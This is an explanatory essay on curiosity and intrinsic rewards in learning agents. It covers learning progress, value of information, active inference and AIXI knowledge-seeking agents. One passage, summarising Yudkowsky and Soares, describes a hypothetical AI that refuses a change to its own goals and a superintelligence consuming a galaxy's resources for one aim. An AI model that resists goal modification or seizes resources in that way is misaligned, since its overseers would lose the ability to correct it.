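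Information gain solves the noise problem in principle, but the reward falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that sought information gain explored well, then drifted towards acting at random because every action was worth the same. This matters if the world changes later. When the simulation added a prize after 2,000 steps and told the agents where it was, those that had sought information gain reached it fastest because their models were accurate. When it added the prize without telling them, agents rewarded for going to rarely visited places found it sooner because they were still moving systematically around the environment. Across 135 types of environment, a mixture of the two rewards was close to the best on all the study's measures. However, these environments were small enough for an exact table of counts, and the agents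 had perfect memory.

### Rewarding progress

Learning progress avoids the need for a full set of beliefs. The agent compares its model's error before and after an update:

$$r = \varepsilon_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

Both errors should be measured on the same data. Otherwise, if a robot moved from a street with unpredictable traffic lights to an empty street, its error would fall and it would earn a reward without having learned anything.

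Compression progress applies the same idea to everything the agent has observed. As Amayuelas and colleagues explain Schmidhuber's theory, the agent earns a reward according to how quickly its record of the past gets shorter as its model improves. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h),$$

where *L*(*h*) is the number of bits needed to store the history *h* with the help of a given model. A hundred flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten take 100 bits to store if the model treats the coin as fair. With the right bias, they take about 47 on average, because the model can give the common outcome a shorter code. Discovering the bias therefore earns about 53 bits, once. A hundred flips of a fair coin take 100 bits under the best possible model, so they earn nothing. A blank screen takes almost no bits to begin with. The drawback is that the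 agent has to keep its history and encode it again after each update.

The table gives the average reward the robot would expect from each object. Learning progress here means how much one flip is expected to reduce the surprise of the next.

| Measure | Coin known to be fair | Unknown coin, first flip | Unknown coin, after five heads and five tails | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
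| Disagreement (variance) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0 |

This version of learning progress is smaller than information gain because it measures only the improvement in predicting the next flip, while learning about the bias improves the prediction of every later flip.

The last three rows fit Berlyne's suggestion that people's curiosity follows an inverted U, weak for stimuli that are too simple or too intense and strongest in between. A reward for progress produces this pattern without anyone specifying the right level of complexity.

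An agent can also measure its progress towards goals. In an experiment by Forestier and colleagues, a robot did this by scoring each attempt on how close the outcome came to its target. Its surroundings included objects it could not control, such as another robot that moved on its own. Oudeyer points out that the robot started without information about which objects these were. It needed no separate test for noise, because practice with an uncontrollable object brought no lasting improvement.

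### Learning-progress monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed a version of this reward for agents that work from images, which they call learning-progress monitoring. The agent uses its model to predict the next observation and records the logarithm of its average squared error. Every so often it retrains the model. It also trains a second network on the recorded errors, to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would make in a given situation. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new one:

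$$r = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where *g* is the second network and ε<sub>t</sub> is the current model's error. For a television showing static, the predicted and actual errors are about equally large, so the difference averages out near zero.

Hou and colleagues tested how quickly this happens with pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With their method, the reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' subtraction method took about 400 steps, and for part of that time the reward was higher for the random digits than for the predictable 0. A third method, which rewards observations for being unlike those already seen, continued to give the random digits a higher reward throughout.

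They then compared seven rewards in a simulation of a car on a hill. They scored each reward by the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
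| Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from situations already seen | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Distance between successive situations | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on Pathak and colleagues' features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

We would expect the collapse in the last row, since the agent can switch that noise on. The lead in the first row is less certain, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the noisy score for learning-progress monitoring had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, more than twice its six-point lead over disagreement. Without noise, learning-progress monitoring came fifth of the seven, so a designer who knows the surroundings are predictable would do better with one of the other rewards.

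Results from a simulated maze with 2,176 positions are similar. With random dots on one wall, the agent using learning-progress monitoring visited 1,434 positions, the most of any method. It also visited the most, 1,340, when a random photograph replaced its view whenever it stood still. Hou and colleagues write that it did best without noise as well, but their averages work out to about 1,269 positions in that condition, against 1,276 for the method that rewards distance from situations already seen. Oddly, the agent covered more ground with a noisy wall than without one, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

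In a version of the Atari game Space Invaders where idling triggered a random photograph, the score with learning-progress monitoring fell by 3.9 per cent, while the method that had done best without noise lost its entire score. Learning-progress monitoring's robustness to noise did not prevent it from finding rare rewards. It began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

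### Why progress is hard to measure

The unknown coin shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose the robot has seen five heads and five tails, and the next flip is heads, so it raises its estimate of the probability of heads from 1/2 to 7/13. It then tests the new model against the old one on the following flip. Surprise is 0.11 bits lower under the new model if that flip is heads, and 0.12 bits higher if it is tails. If the new estimate is right, the average improvement is only 0.004 bits. The robot would have to test both models on nearly 700 more flips before the random error in its average shrank to the size of the improvement, and by then it would have a much better estimate of the coin's bias.

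This is why Hou and colleagues use a second network. They prove that a reward based on one earlier model can be negative even when the agent has gained information, and that averaging over the earlier models' errors prevents this. Their proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one observation to the next. The theorem shows that the averaged reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that both are zero together. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that one rises with the other, because it doesn't rule out a higher reward for the less informative of two observations.

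Progress can also come in jumps, with long gaps between them. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, studied this with a model made of hypotheses in plain English. Their system explores a text game in which water turns seeds into plants, a grown plant feeds a small animal, and two grown plants feed a large one. A language model predicts the outcome of each action with the help of the current hypotheses. A second one proposes new hypotheses, which the system usually keeps only if they make the latest observations more probable. A small reinforcement-learning agent chooses the actions, and Levy and colleagues compared several intrinsic rewards for it. Two of them were prediction error and the absolute value of learning progress:

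$$r_{\text{error}} = -\log P(s' \mid s, a, H_t), \qquad r_{\text{progress}} = \big|\log P(s' \mid s, a, H_{t-1}) - \log P(s' \mid s, a, H_t)\big|,$$

where *s'* is the outcome of action *a* in situation *s*, and *H*<sub>t</sub> is the set of hypotheses after round *t*. The absolute value means that the agent also earns a reward where the predictions have become worse, which may be a sign of forgetting.

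Levy and colleagues scored the predictions over 400 rounds on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than having no hypotheses. For growing plants, the agent rewarded for prediction error scored 0.62 and one that acted at random scored 0.34. The agent rewarded for progress scored −0.07, so its predictions were slightly worse than they would have been with no hypotheses. The three agents ranked in the same order for both kinds of animal.

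The progress reward failed because the hypotheses seldom changed. At first the system accepted about a fifth of the proposed sets of hypotheses, but this later fell to about 2 per cent. At that rate, five proposals a round give about a one in ten chance of any change. When nothing changes, the old and new hypotheses are identical, so every action earns a reward of exactly zero. The agent therefore acted randomly, which in this game mostly means walking from one object to another, and the hypotheses came to explain little besides walking.

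The result does not show that prediction error is generally the better reward. The game has no noisy television, and its more complex events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. Prediction error therefore led the agent directly to the events it most needed to study. Levy and colleagues do not expect prediction error to order events this way in more complex environments.

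They also tried averaging progress over time within each of six kinds of event, such as picking up an object or growing a plant. The score for plants rose to 0.42, which beat acting at random but not prediction error. However, a person had to define the six kinds and decide how much weight to give past progress. When each round kept less than 90 per cent of the previous average, the reward faded before the hypotheses could improve, and the agent kept relapsing into random behaviour. Keeping nearly all of the average meant that the agent went on earning rewards for things it had learned long before. Levy and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of prediction error so that the reward never disappears, but someone would have to decide how much to add.

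## The case that an agent's goals already make it seek knowledge

A designer who wants to reward learning has to decide how to measure it and how much weight to give it. Some researchers argue that a capable agent makes both decisions unnecessary, because its ordinary goals already give it reason to investigate. For example, a delivery robot that plans well will phone the bridge keeper to ask about closures because they affect its route, but it has no reason to ask about the colour of the railings.

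### What a check is worth

Suppose a report recommends a road, and the robot thinks the road is safe with probability 0.8. The road earns 5 points if it is safe and loses 10 if it is not. Another road always earns 1 point. If the robot follows the report, it expects to earn 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which is more than it would earn on the other road.

Now suppose the robot can first find out for certain whether the road is safe. It will take the reported road in the 80 per cent of cases where the road is safe and the other road in the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points. The check is therefore worth up to 2.2 points. This is its value of information, the difference between what the agent expects to earn if it learns the result before acting and what it expects to earn if it does not:

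$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o p(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a],$$

where *a* is an action, *o* a possible result of the check and *u* the points earned.

The check is valuable only when its result would change the robot's decision. Let *q* be the chance that the reported road is unsafe. If *q* is below 4/15, or about 27 per cent, the robot would take the reported road without checking. A perfect check then saves it 11 points whenever the road is unsafe, so the check is worth 11*q* on average. If *q* is above 4/15, the robot would take the other road without checking. The check then helps only when it shows that the reported road is safe, which gains the robot 4 points, so it is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average.

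The check's value peaks at 2.9 points when *q* is 27 per cent. Expected information gain peaks at 50 per cent, where the check provides a full bit but is worth only 2 points. If the robot loses half a point by checking, it should check whenever *q* is between about 4.5 and 87.5 per cent.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He imagined a bettor who knows that the champion jockey will ride a certain horse, along with many other facts about the race. The fact about the jockey supports one probability that the horse will win, and all the facts together support another. The theory Ayer was criticizing treats each probability as correct relative to its evidence, so it gives the bettor no reason to use all the facts.

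I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which compares choosing an action before seeing a result with choosing it afterwards. The table applies the proof to the two roads. Each entry is the chance of a result multiplied by what the road would then earn.

| | Check finds the road safe | Check finds it unsafe | Total |
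|---|---|---|---|
| Reported road | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Other road | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Better road for each result | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

A robot that doesn't check has to choose one road for both columns, so the best it can do is 2. A robot that checks can take the higher entry in each column. This can never come to less than the best single road, because the robot is always free to choose that road whatever the result. In general,

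$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k),$$

where *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for action *j* and result *k*. Free information therefore never lowers the agent's expected utility, and it raises it unless one action is best whatever the result.

Frank Ramsey had proved this before Good in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a short note first published in 1990, sixty years after his death. Torsell found a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good also applied his result to memory. An agent that consults its own records is making an observation, so it should use everything it has stored as long as looking things up takes almost no effort.

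One of the theorem's several conditions is that the information must be free, in time as well as money. Even free information can do harm if observing changes the thing the agent is deciding about. If a rival firm blocks the road whenever it sees the robot's camera at the riverbank, for example, the robot may do better not to look. This conflicts with Bayesian lore, which, according to Wheeler, holds that learning is never really free in apparent exceptions to the theorem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and then examines the proof's assumptions.

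The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action given the new probabilities. Good assumed that the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's proof to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the bridge through fog.

### A confident mistake

The theorem concerns the agent's own expectations, and this is its most important limitation when the agent's inputs are inadequate. Suppose reports of safe roads are false one time in five, but the robot believes they are false one time in a hundred. It expects 4.85 points if it acts on a report and 4.96 if it checks first, so it expects a perfect check to add only 0.11. If checking takes away 0.5 points, the robot doesn't check. It then averages 2 points a trip, when checking every time would have averaged 3.7 after the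 deduction.

A less reliable check is worth nothing to this robot. Suppose it could telephone, free of charge, a keeper who is right nine times in ten. If the keeper warned that the road was unsafe, the robot would raise its estimate of the danger from 1 per cent to about 8, which is still below the 27 per cent at which it would change roads. No answer could affect its decision. Warnings from two keepers with independent information, however, would raise the estimate to 45 per cent, enough to make it change roads. The two calls together are worth about 0.05 points, but a robot that evaluated one call at a time would never make the first, because each call alone is worth zero.

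A curiosity drive would not easily solve the problem. If the designer rewarded expected information gain, the robot would calculate that gain from the same mistaken belief and expect only 0.08 bits from a perfect check. The reward would have to be about 4.8 points per bit to make the check worthwhile. At that rate, the robot would also give up nearly the whole value of a safe trip to learn something irrelevant, such as the colour of some railings.

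If the robot can see when a trip goes badly, it will soon learn that its estimate is too low. Suppose it starts out as confident in its estimate of 1 per cent as if it had seen one bad trip in a hundred. After 25 trips, five of them bad, its estimate rises to 4.8 per cent and it starts to check. If it can't see the bad outcomes, perhaps because parcels arrive damaged and only the customers find out, its estimate may stay at 1 per cent permanently.

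Those who think ordinary goals are enough can reply that the robot should never have treated its figure of 1 per cent as settled. If it allowed a 5 per cent chance that a fifth of reports are false, it would expect to gain 85 points across a thousand trips from knowing the true rate. It would lose that many points by making 170 checks, so a robot that planned that far ahead would make some. This is a good reply, but it requires the robot to doubt its source before seeing any sign of trouble.

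### Curious behaviour without curiosity

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, defends the general view in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks people use the word "curiosity" for three different things: something people enjoy and value for its own sake, the drive that evolution used to make them explore, and a set of behaviours that help anyone learn how the world works. An AI system that achieves difficult goals will probably need the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and investigating them until it can explain them. Soares argues that this doesn't show the system will have the drive, let alone value curiosity for its own sake.

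Soares compares curiosity with the survival instinct. In Stuart Russell's phrase, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot that understands this can reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck because the plan ends without coffee, even if the robot has no fear of death. Soares acknowledges that an AI system might develop something like a human drive anyway.

People also seek knowledge without being curious about it. Someone whose boiler has broken may read forty pages of a dull manual because they want hot water, though they would put it down if they were reading only out of curiosity.

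One commenter on Soares's essay argues that even curious behaviour is useful only if the world is unpredictable enough to be worth studying, but not so unpredictable that the knowledge is soon useless. The agent also needs a memory and enough time left to benefit from what it learns. A kitten has to learn to hunt by playing because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, but an engineer can copy a trained network into every new robotic cat.

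The commenter adds that a large group of robots could explore even if none of them were curious. Suppose a thousand delivery robots pool their records, which give a 5 per cent chance that the ring road is faster than the bridge. Each robot picks one of the two possibilities at random, weighted by these odds, and acts as if it were certain. About fifty take the ring road, and all thousand learn from the results. This method, called posterior sampling, works best when failures do little damage. A firm with one expensive robot has no other robots' records to pool, and can't risk letting it act on a guess with complete confidence.

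### Whether an incurious machine would choose to be curious

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask whether a highly intelligent AI system without a feeling of curiosity would give itself one. One might argue that it would, because otherwise it would miss facts it needed. They call this a false dilemma, because a system can also investigate by estimating the value of information.

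One objection is that some discoveries are too unlikely for any estimate to recommend looking for them, as when a person digs at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people are not equally curious about everything. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them a little curious, and waking up with their hand still attached doesn't make them curious at all. Evolution shaped these instincts through cases where looking proved useful. An AI system could study the same cases, form the general idea of information that turns out useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and set aside some time to look for it. It might always investigate squawks but dig up odd soil only when digging takes little effort.

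They also think human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. People long found Thor's anger a satisfying explanation for lightning, and many students are bored by the mathematics that actually explains it.

They then consider whether the pleasure of curiosity could persuade the system to adopt it. In their example, an AI system wants only to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It correctly predicts that a curious version of itself would enjoy learning and not want to change back. But that version would spend resources on interesting questions and make fewer cubes, so the present system rejects the change. They compare the offer to a pill that would make a person love opening car doors but would not help that person buy groceries.

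Chess provides a simpler analogy. AlphaZero has no built-in drive to protect its queen. Someone might think a chess program needs one because the queen is too important to leave to calculation, but AlphaZero protects the queen when that helps it win and sacrifices it when that is better. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about pawns, which a player will use better without being attached to them.

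The analogy is more convincing for trained agents than for agents still in training. AlphaZero learned what a queen is worth from millions of games that each ended in a result, but an agent that never opens a box gets no feedback about what was inside. Yudkowsky and Soares consider pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but accept that an AI might come to value some kinds of investigation for their own sake. They are more confident that any such drive would differ from human curiosity.

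### When a good planner stops exploring

An agent that explores only to serve its goals also stops when exploring more would no longer help. Suppose the robot's usual road earns 10 points. A new road probably earns 8, but has a one in ten chance of earning 12. The robot expects 8.4 points from its first trip on the new road, 1.6 fewer than on the usual road. If the new road turns out to be better, the robot gains 2 points on every later trip, so the expected gain is 0.2 points per remaining delivery. The trial is worthwhile if more than eight deliveries remain after it. Assuming that each road always earns the same, one trip shows which is better, and the robot never has to try the worse road again.

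Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe the same behaviour in AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly under uncertainty. AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and it "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. They contrast this with bonuses that reward any novelty. AIXI would not keep watching the noisy television, for instance, unless doing so helped it earn reward.

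When a great deal is at stake, an agent may explore for a very long time before it stops. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about eating the tastiest cheesecake. It might spend a million years and the resources of a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, and then make the best one for the rest of time, with boredom playing no part in either stage.

### Before the agent can plan

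An agent needs a reasonably good model to estimate what a check is worth, and it has to get that model from somewhere. Another commenter on Soares's essay accepts that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour but asks, "how do you get there?" This commenter expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, because a drive lets an agent improve its model and abilities through free play. For example, an agent that has never scored in Montezuma's Revenge may not know that keys exist or earn points. It then estimates the value of information as zero for every action, which gives it no guidance on what to try.

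A drive may therefore be close to essential early in reinforcement learning, when the agent knows too little to plan, and unnecessary later, when it can see that considering more options would serve its goal. Designers could then switch the drive off, but removing a reward doesn't erase the habits it has produced. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that an AI system rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

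Oudeyer notes that even an experienced Bayesian planner can consider only the hypotheses it started with, like the baby who could not think of a chair as a step. The calculations also become unmanageable for problems of moderate size. With ten possible checks that each have two possible results, there are 3.2 million sequences of five checks and their results. Oudeyer therefore favours rules of thumb such as learning progress, which an agent can apply without knowing in advance what it might discover.

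Yudkowsky and Soares's general category of unexpectedly useful information is a partial answer. An agent can set aside time for odd patches of soil without a hypothesis about treasure. But to judge how much time, it needs a record of similar investigations and their results. A newly built robot has no such record, though it could use someone else's. The commenter who described the robotic cats points out that people have already recorded an enormous number of experiments, mistakes and stunts, and that a network might learn enough from these to need little exploration of its own.

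### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, combines goals and information gain in a single score. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe. It also represents its goals as predictions, so that a delivery robot "expects" to see its parcels arrive, and it acts to make those predictions come true. To compare plans, it computes a quantity called expected free energy and chooses the plan with the lowest value. For a single future step, *Mind Dreamer* (2026) gives the formula as

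$$G(\pi) = -\,I(s; o \mid \pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p(o)\big].$$

Here π is the plan, *s* is the hidden state of the world, and *o* is what the agent will observe. *I*(*s*; *o* | π) is the expected information gain about *s*, *q* represents the agent's predictions, and *p*(*o*) represents how strongly the agent prefers each observation. A plan scores well if it is informative or leads to preferred observations. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

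Suppose the robot gives the bridge even odds of being open. Calling a perfectly reliable keeper would give it 1 bit of information, or 0.69 nats. If the robot prefers a quiet minute to a minute on the telephone by 0.5 nats, it will call. By the same formula, it will also call to ask what colour the railings are, provided the colour is a hidden state in its model, because that answer is worth 0.69 nats too. An agent that cared only about the value of information would not make the second call. If the robot plans several steps ahead, knowing about the bridge also helps it reach the observations it prefers later, which favours the useful question. But the information term still works like a curiosity drive with a fixed weight.

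Some researchers make the weight on information gain adjustable, so the designer must again decide how much curiosity to add. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that an agent with enough weight on information gain will learn consistently and keep its total losses bounded. With too little, it may settle for an early success and leave its uncertainty unresolved, while too much leads to needless exploration. The weight needed depends partly on how uncertain the agent is at the start and whether its observations allow it to tell the possibilities apart. *Pragmatic Curiosity* proposes raising the weight when useful information is scarce compared with the expected loss, and lowering it as the agent approaches the certainty it needs.

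In some models the information term has no effect on which plan the agent chooses. If the world follows linear rules and the sensors have the same normally distributed noise everywhere, every plan reduces the agent's uncertainty by the same amount. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) credits this result to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, and shows that the term can favour some plans over others when the noise depends on the state, as when a camera gives a clearer view of the bridge from the riverbank. Even then, it may be too weak to change the agent's behaviour. In one test with an informative cue away from the route to the goal, the pull towards the cue was 1.72 nats and the pull away from it was 4.49 nats.

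### The dark room

Active inference developed from the idea that brains try to minimize surprise. Critics object that an animal that did only this would find a dark room and stay there. In the earlier example of two coins and a blank screen, a robot that minimized surprise would watch the screen. Godfrey-Smith (2026) adds that action is for getting things done, whether or not the results are surprising.

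A common answer is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *H*[*S*] is the average surprise of its sensory states considered alone, and *H*[*S* | *m*] is their average surprise under the agent's model *m*. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that only *H*[*S* | *m*] matters, and that most agents would find confinement in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* allows that a bat might not. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark call the expectations that move animals to act "optimistic predictions". An animal in a famine still expects a healthy level of blood sugar, so it looks for food to bring its actual level closer to the one it expects.

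The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone worry that this makes the theory trivial, since its explanation seems to be only that animals leave dark rooms because they predict they will not stay. A hungry animal could also remove its prediction error by ceasing to expect food. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that animals hold some predictions more firmly than others. Predictions about the body's basic needs are innate and hard to change, whereas a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may revise that expectation after a few bad results. In their response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone call the appeal to optimism elegant and even poetic.

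A robot's designer would have to supply the firm predictions. A robot that firmly predicts it will deliver parcels behaves much like one rewarded for delivering them, so this answer keeps the robot out of the dark room by giving it an ordinary goal.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on information gain instead. To avoid surprise over the long term, an agent has to learn about the world now, even if this means more surprise for a while. If the robot has no preference among the things it might see, the blank screen and the fair coin score the same under the formula for expected free energy. The coin of unknown bias scores 0.28 bits better on the first flip, so the robot watches that coin.

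Sun and Firestone objected that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't seem to bring useful knowledge even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such cases in detail. They defend the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, such as models of eye movements, rather than as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

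Their answer also works only while there is something left to learn. Once the robot knows the coin's bias, all three objects score the same. The robot would then have no reason to leave the dark room unless it had a goal, such as delivering parcels.

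## The case for agents whose only goal is knowledge

An ordinary goal is one way to get a robot out of the dark room. Laurent Orseau, then a computer scientist at AgroParisTech in Paris, tried removing every goal except learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes his agent, which needs no teacher to give it rewards because it only tries to explore its world as well as possible. He built it by changing one part of AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent.

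### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an introductory web page, presents it as an answer to the question of how an agent should act if computing power were unlimited and it could assume almost nothing about its surroundings. Hutter's main assumption is that some computer program could generate the agent's inputs, or at least their probabilities. AIXI starts with every such program as a hypothesis and predicts each input *e* by a weighted average:

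$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e), \qquad \text{with starting weights } w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here ν is a possible environment, ν(*e*) is the probability of the input under ν, and *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight, but no computable environment starts at zero. After each input, AIXI multiplies every environment's weight by ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*). If ν(*e*) is 0.9 and the average, ξ(*e*), is 0.6, the weight of ν grows by half.

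AIXI chooses an action by calculating the expected total reward of every possible plan, where a plan specifies how it would respond to each input. It takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result and recalculates. It values knowledge only as a means to reward.

### Replacing reward with knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent keeps AIXI's hypotheses, weights and planning, but puts a measure of learning where the reward was. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three such measures:

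$$u_{\text{square}} = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{KL}} = H(w) - H(w \mid e),$$

where *H*(*w*) is the entropy of the agent's weights. The square and Shannon agents are entropy-seeking, which means they score best when they receive inputs they thought improbable. The KL agent is information-seeking, because its score is its information gain about which environment it is in.

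Suppose the delivery robot thinks the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. It can look either at the bridge or at a screen that shows one of 16 symbols at random, and it already knows how the screen works.

| Average score | Look at the bridge | Watch the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Shannon (bits) | 1 | 4 |
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0 |

Both entropy-seeking agents watch the screen, and they would go on watching it forever. This is the noisy-TV problem again, and even unlimited computing power doesn't solve it. The information-seeking agent looks at the bridge because its expected score leaves out the part of the entropy that is due to chance:

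$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{KL}}] = H(\xi) - \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu).$$

In a deterministic environment, the same actions always produce the same inputs. If all the agent's hypotheses are deterministic, the second term is zero, so the Shannon agent and the information-seeking agent have the same expected score. Orseau designed his first knowledge-seeking agent for deterministic environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), he conceded that in other environments the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

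Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, found that entropy-seeking can fail even without noisy inputs. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop, after which no more inputs arrive. In their example, one action would show the agent which of two environments it is in, but produces an input only one time in ten. Another action produces an input half the time, but the input is the same in both environments. With the raw probabilities, the agent picks the useless action because its Shannon score is 0.5, compared with 0.43 for the informative one. Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the input probabilities to add up to one, which changes the scores to 1 for the informative action and 0 for the useless one.

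Like AIXI, these agents plan ahead. An information-seeking robot would drive down ten familiar streets to reach an unfamiliar one. But deliveries aren't part of its goal, so its designer doesn't have to weigh learning against them.

### How well they learn

Leike and Hutter report that, in deterministic computable environments, both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible at their own goal. The gap between the knowledge an agent can expect from its own plan and the most that any plan could provide shrinks to zero. Orseau's original proof covers only certain horizon functions, which set how much weight an agent gives each future step.

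*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that, in environments that involve chance, the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. AIXI learns how well its own plan will do, but not in general what would happen if it acted differently.

An agent can learn about a road without driving it. Suppose a robot starts with 1,024 equally likely maps of the town. It has 10 bits of information to gain in total, so its expected gain cannot stay large forever. If the remaining maps disagreed about where an untried road leads, driving it would be informative, so the robot would have a reason to try it. Once no plan offers a worthwhile gain, the maps that are still fairly probable must agree about every road the robot could take.

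The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Even the class of all computable environments excludes a town with a second ideal robot in it, because no program can compute what that robot will do. The agent also cannot learn about options it has lost, such as a road beyond a collapsed bridge. And the guarantee covers only what happens eventually, so it sets no limit on how long the learning takes.

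Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because it would have nothing left to learn there. Orseau notes that an agent that wants to predict all its possible futures could instead succeed by jumping into a trap where every action has the same result. But even an information-seeking agent can avoid only the traps it expects. Aslanides points out that an agent that doesn't know in advance which actions lead to traps will have a hard time learning and performing well, and that an information-seeking robot might discover that a bridge is rotten by falling through it.

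No computer can run the ideal versions of these agents. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, a program can approach a nearly optimal policy. The program always has a provisional answer and eventually settles on a good one, but nobody can tell when it has. The only method they found for an exactly optimal policy also needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can.

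An agent can also pursue knowledge only part of the time. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally seeks reward, but it checks how much information it could gain. If the amount exceeds a threshold, the agent sets reward aside and follows an information-seeking policy for a whole planning period. The threshold falls over time, so smaller potential gains become enough to trigger exploration. With suitable discounting of future reward, this exploration makes BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrink to zero in every computable environment.

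### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of these agents in a maze of ten by ten tiles. One tile was a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four. An agent lost one point for walking over an empty tile and ten for hitting a wall. It could detect only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall, so it could recognize the dispenser only by standing on it and receiving points. Each agent planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The knowledge-seekers' score was the share of the maze they visited.

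In one condition, the agents knew the maze's layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was. After they found the dispenser, there was nothing more to learn. But its rewards were still unpredictable, and each carried about 0.81 bits by the Shannon measure, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent expected to learn nothing more anywhere, so it wandered at random and covered slightly more of the maze.

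In the other condition the agents also had to learn the layout, and they kept a separate estimate for every tile. All three explored more, and the information-seeking agent explored far more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. Even then it kept revisiting tiles, because each visit slightly improved its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

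Aslanides (2016) describes a direct test of noise in *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the web page. One tile in the maze produced random inputs and no reward. Both entropy-seeking agents stayed there and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

In one maze in the thesis, which had a random dispenser, both entropy-seeking agents earned significantly more reward than the agent that was trying to earn reward. Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward-seeking agent's lower score. The entropy-seeking agents' success is easier to understand, since the reward and the randomness came from the same tile. If the dispenser had dispensed reward every time, it would soon have become predictable and they would have had no reason to stay.

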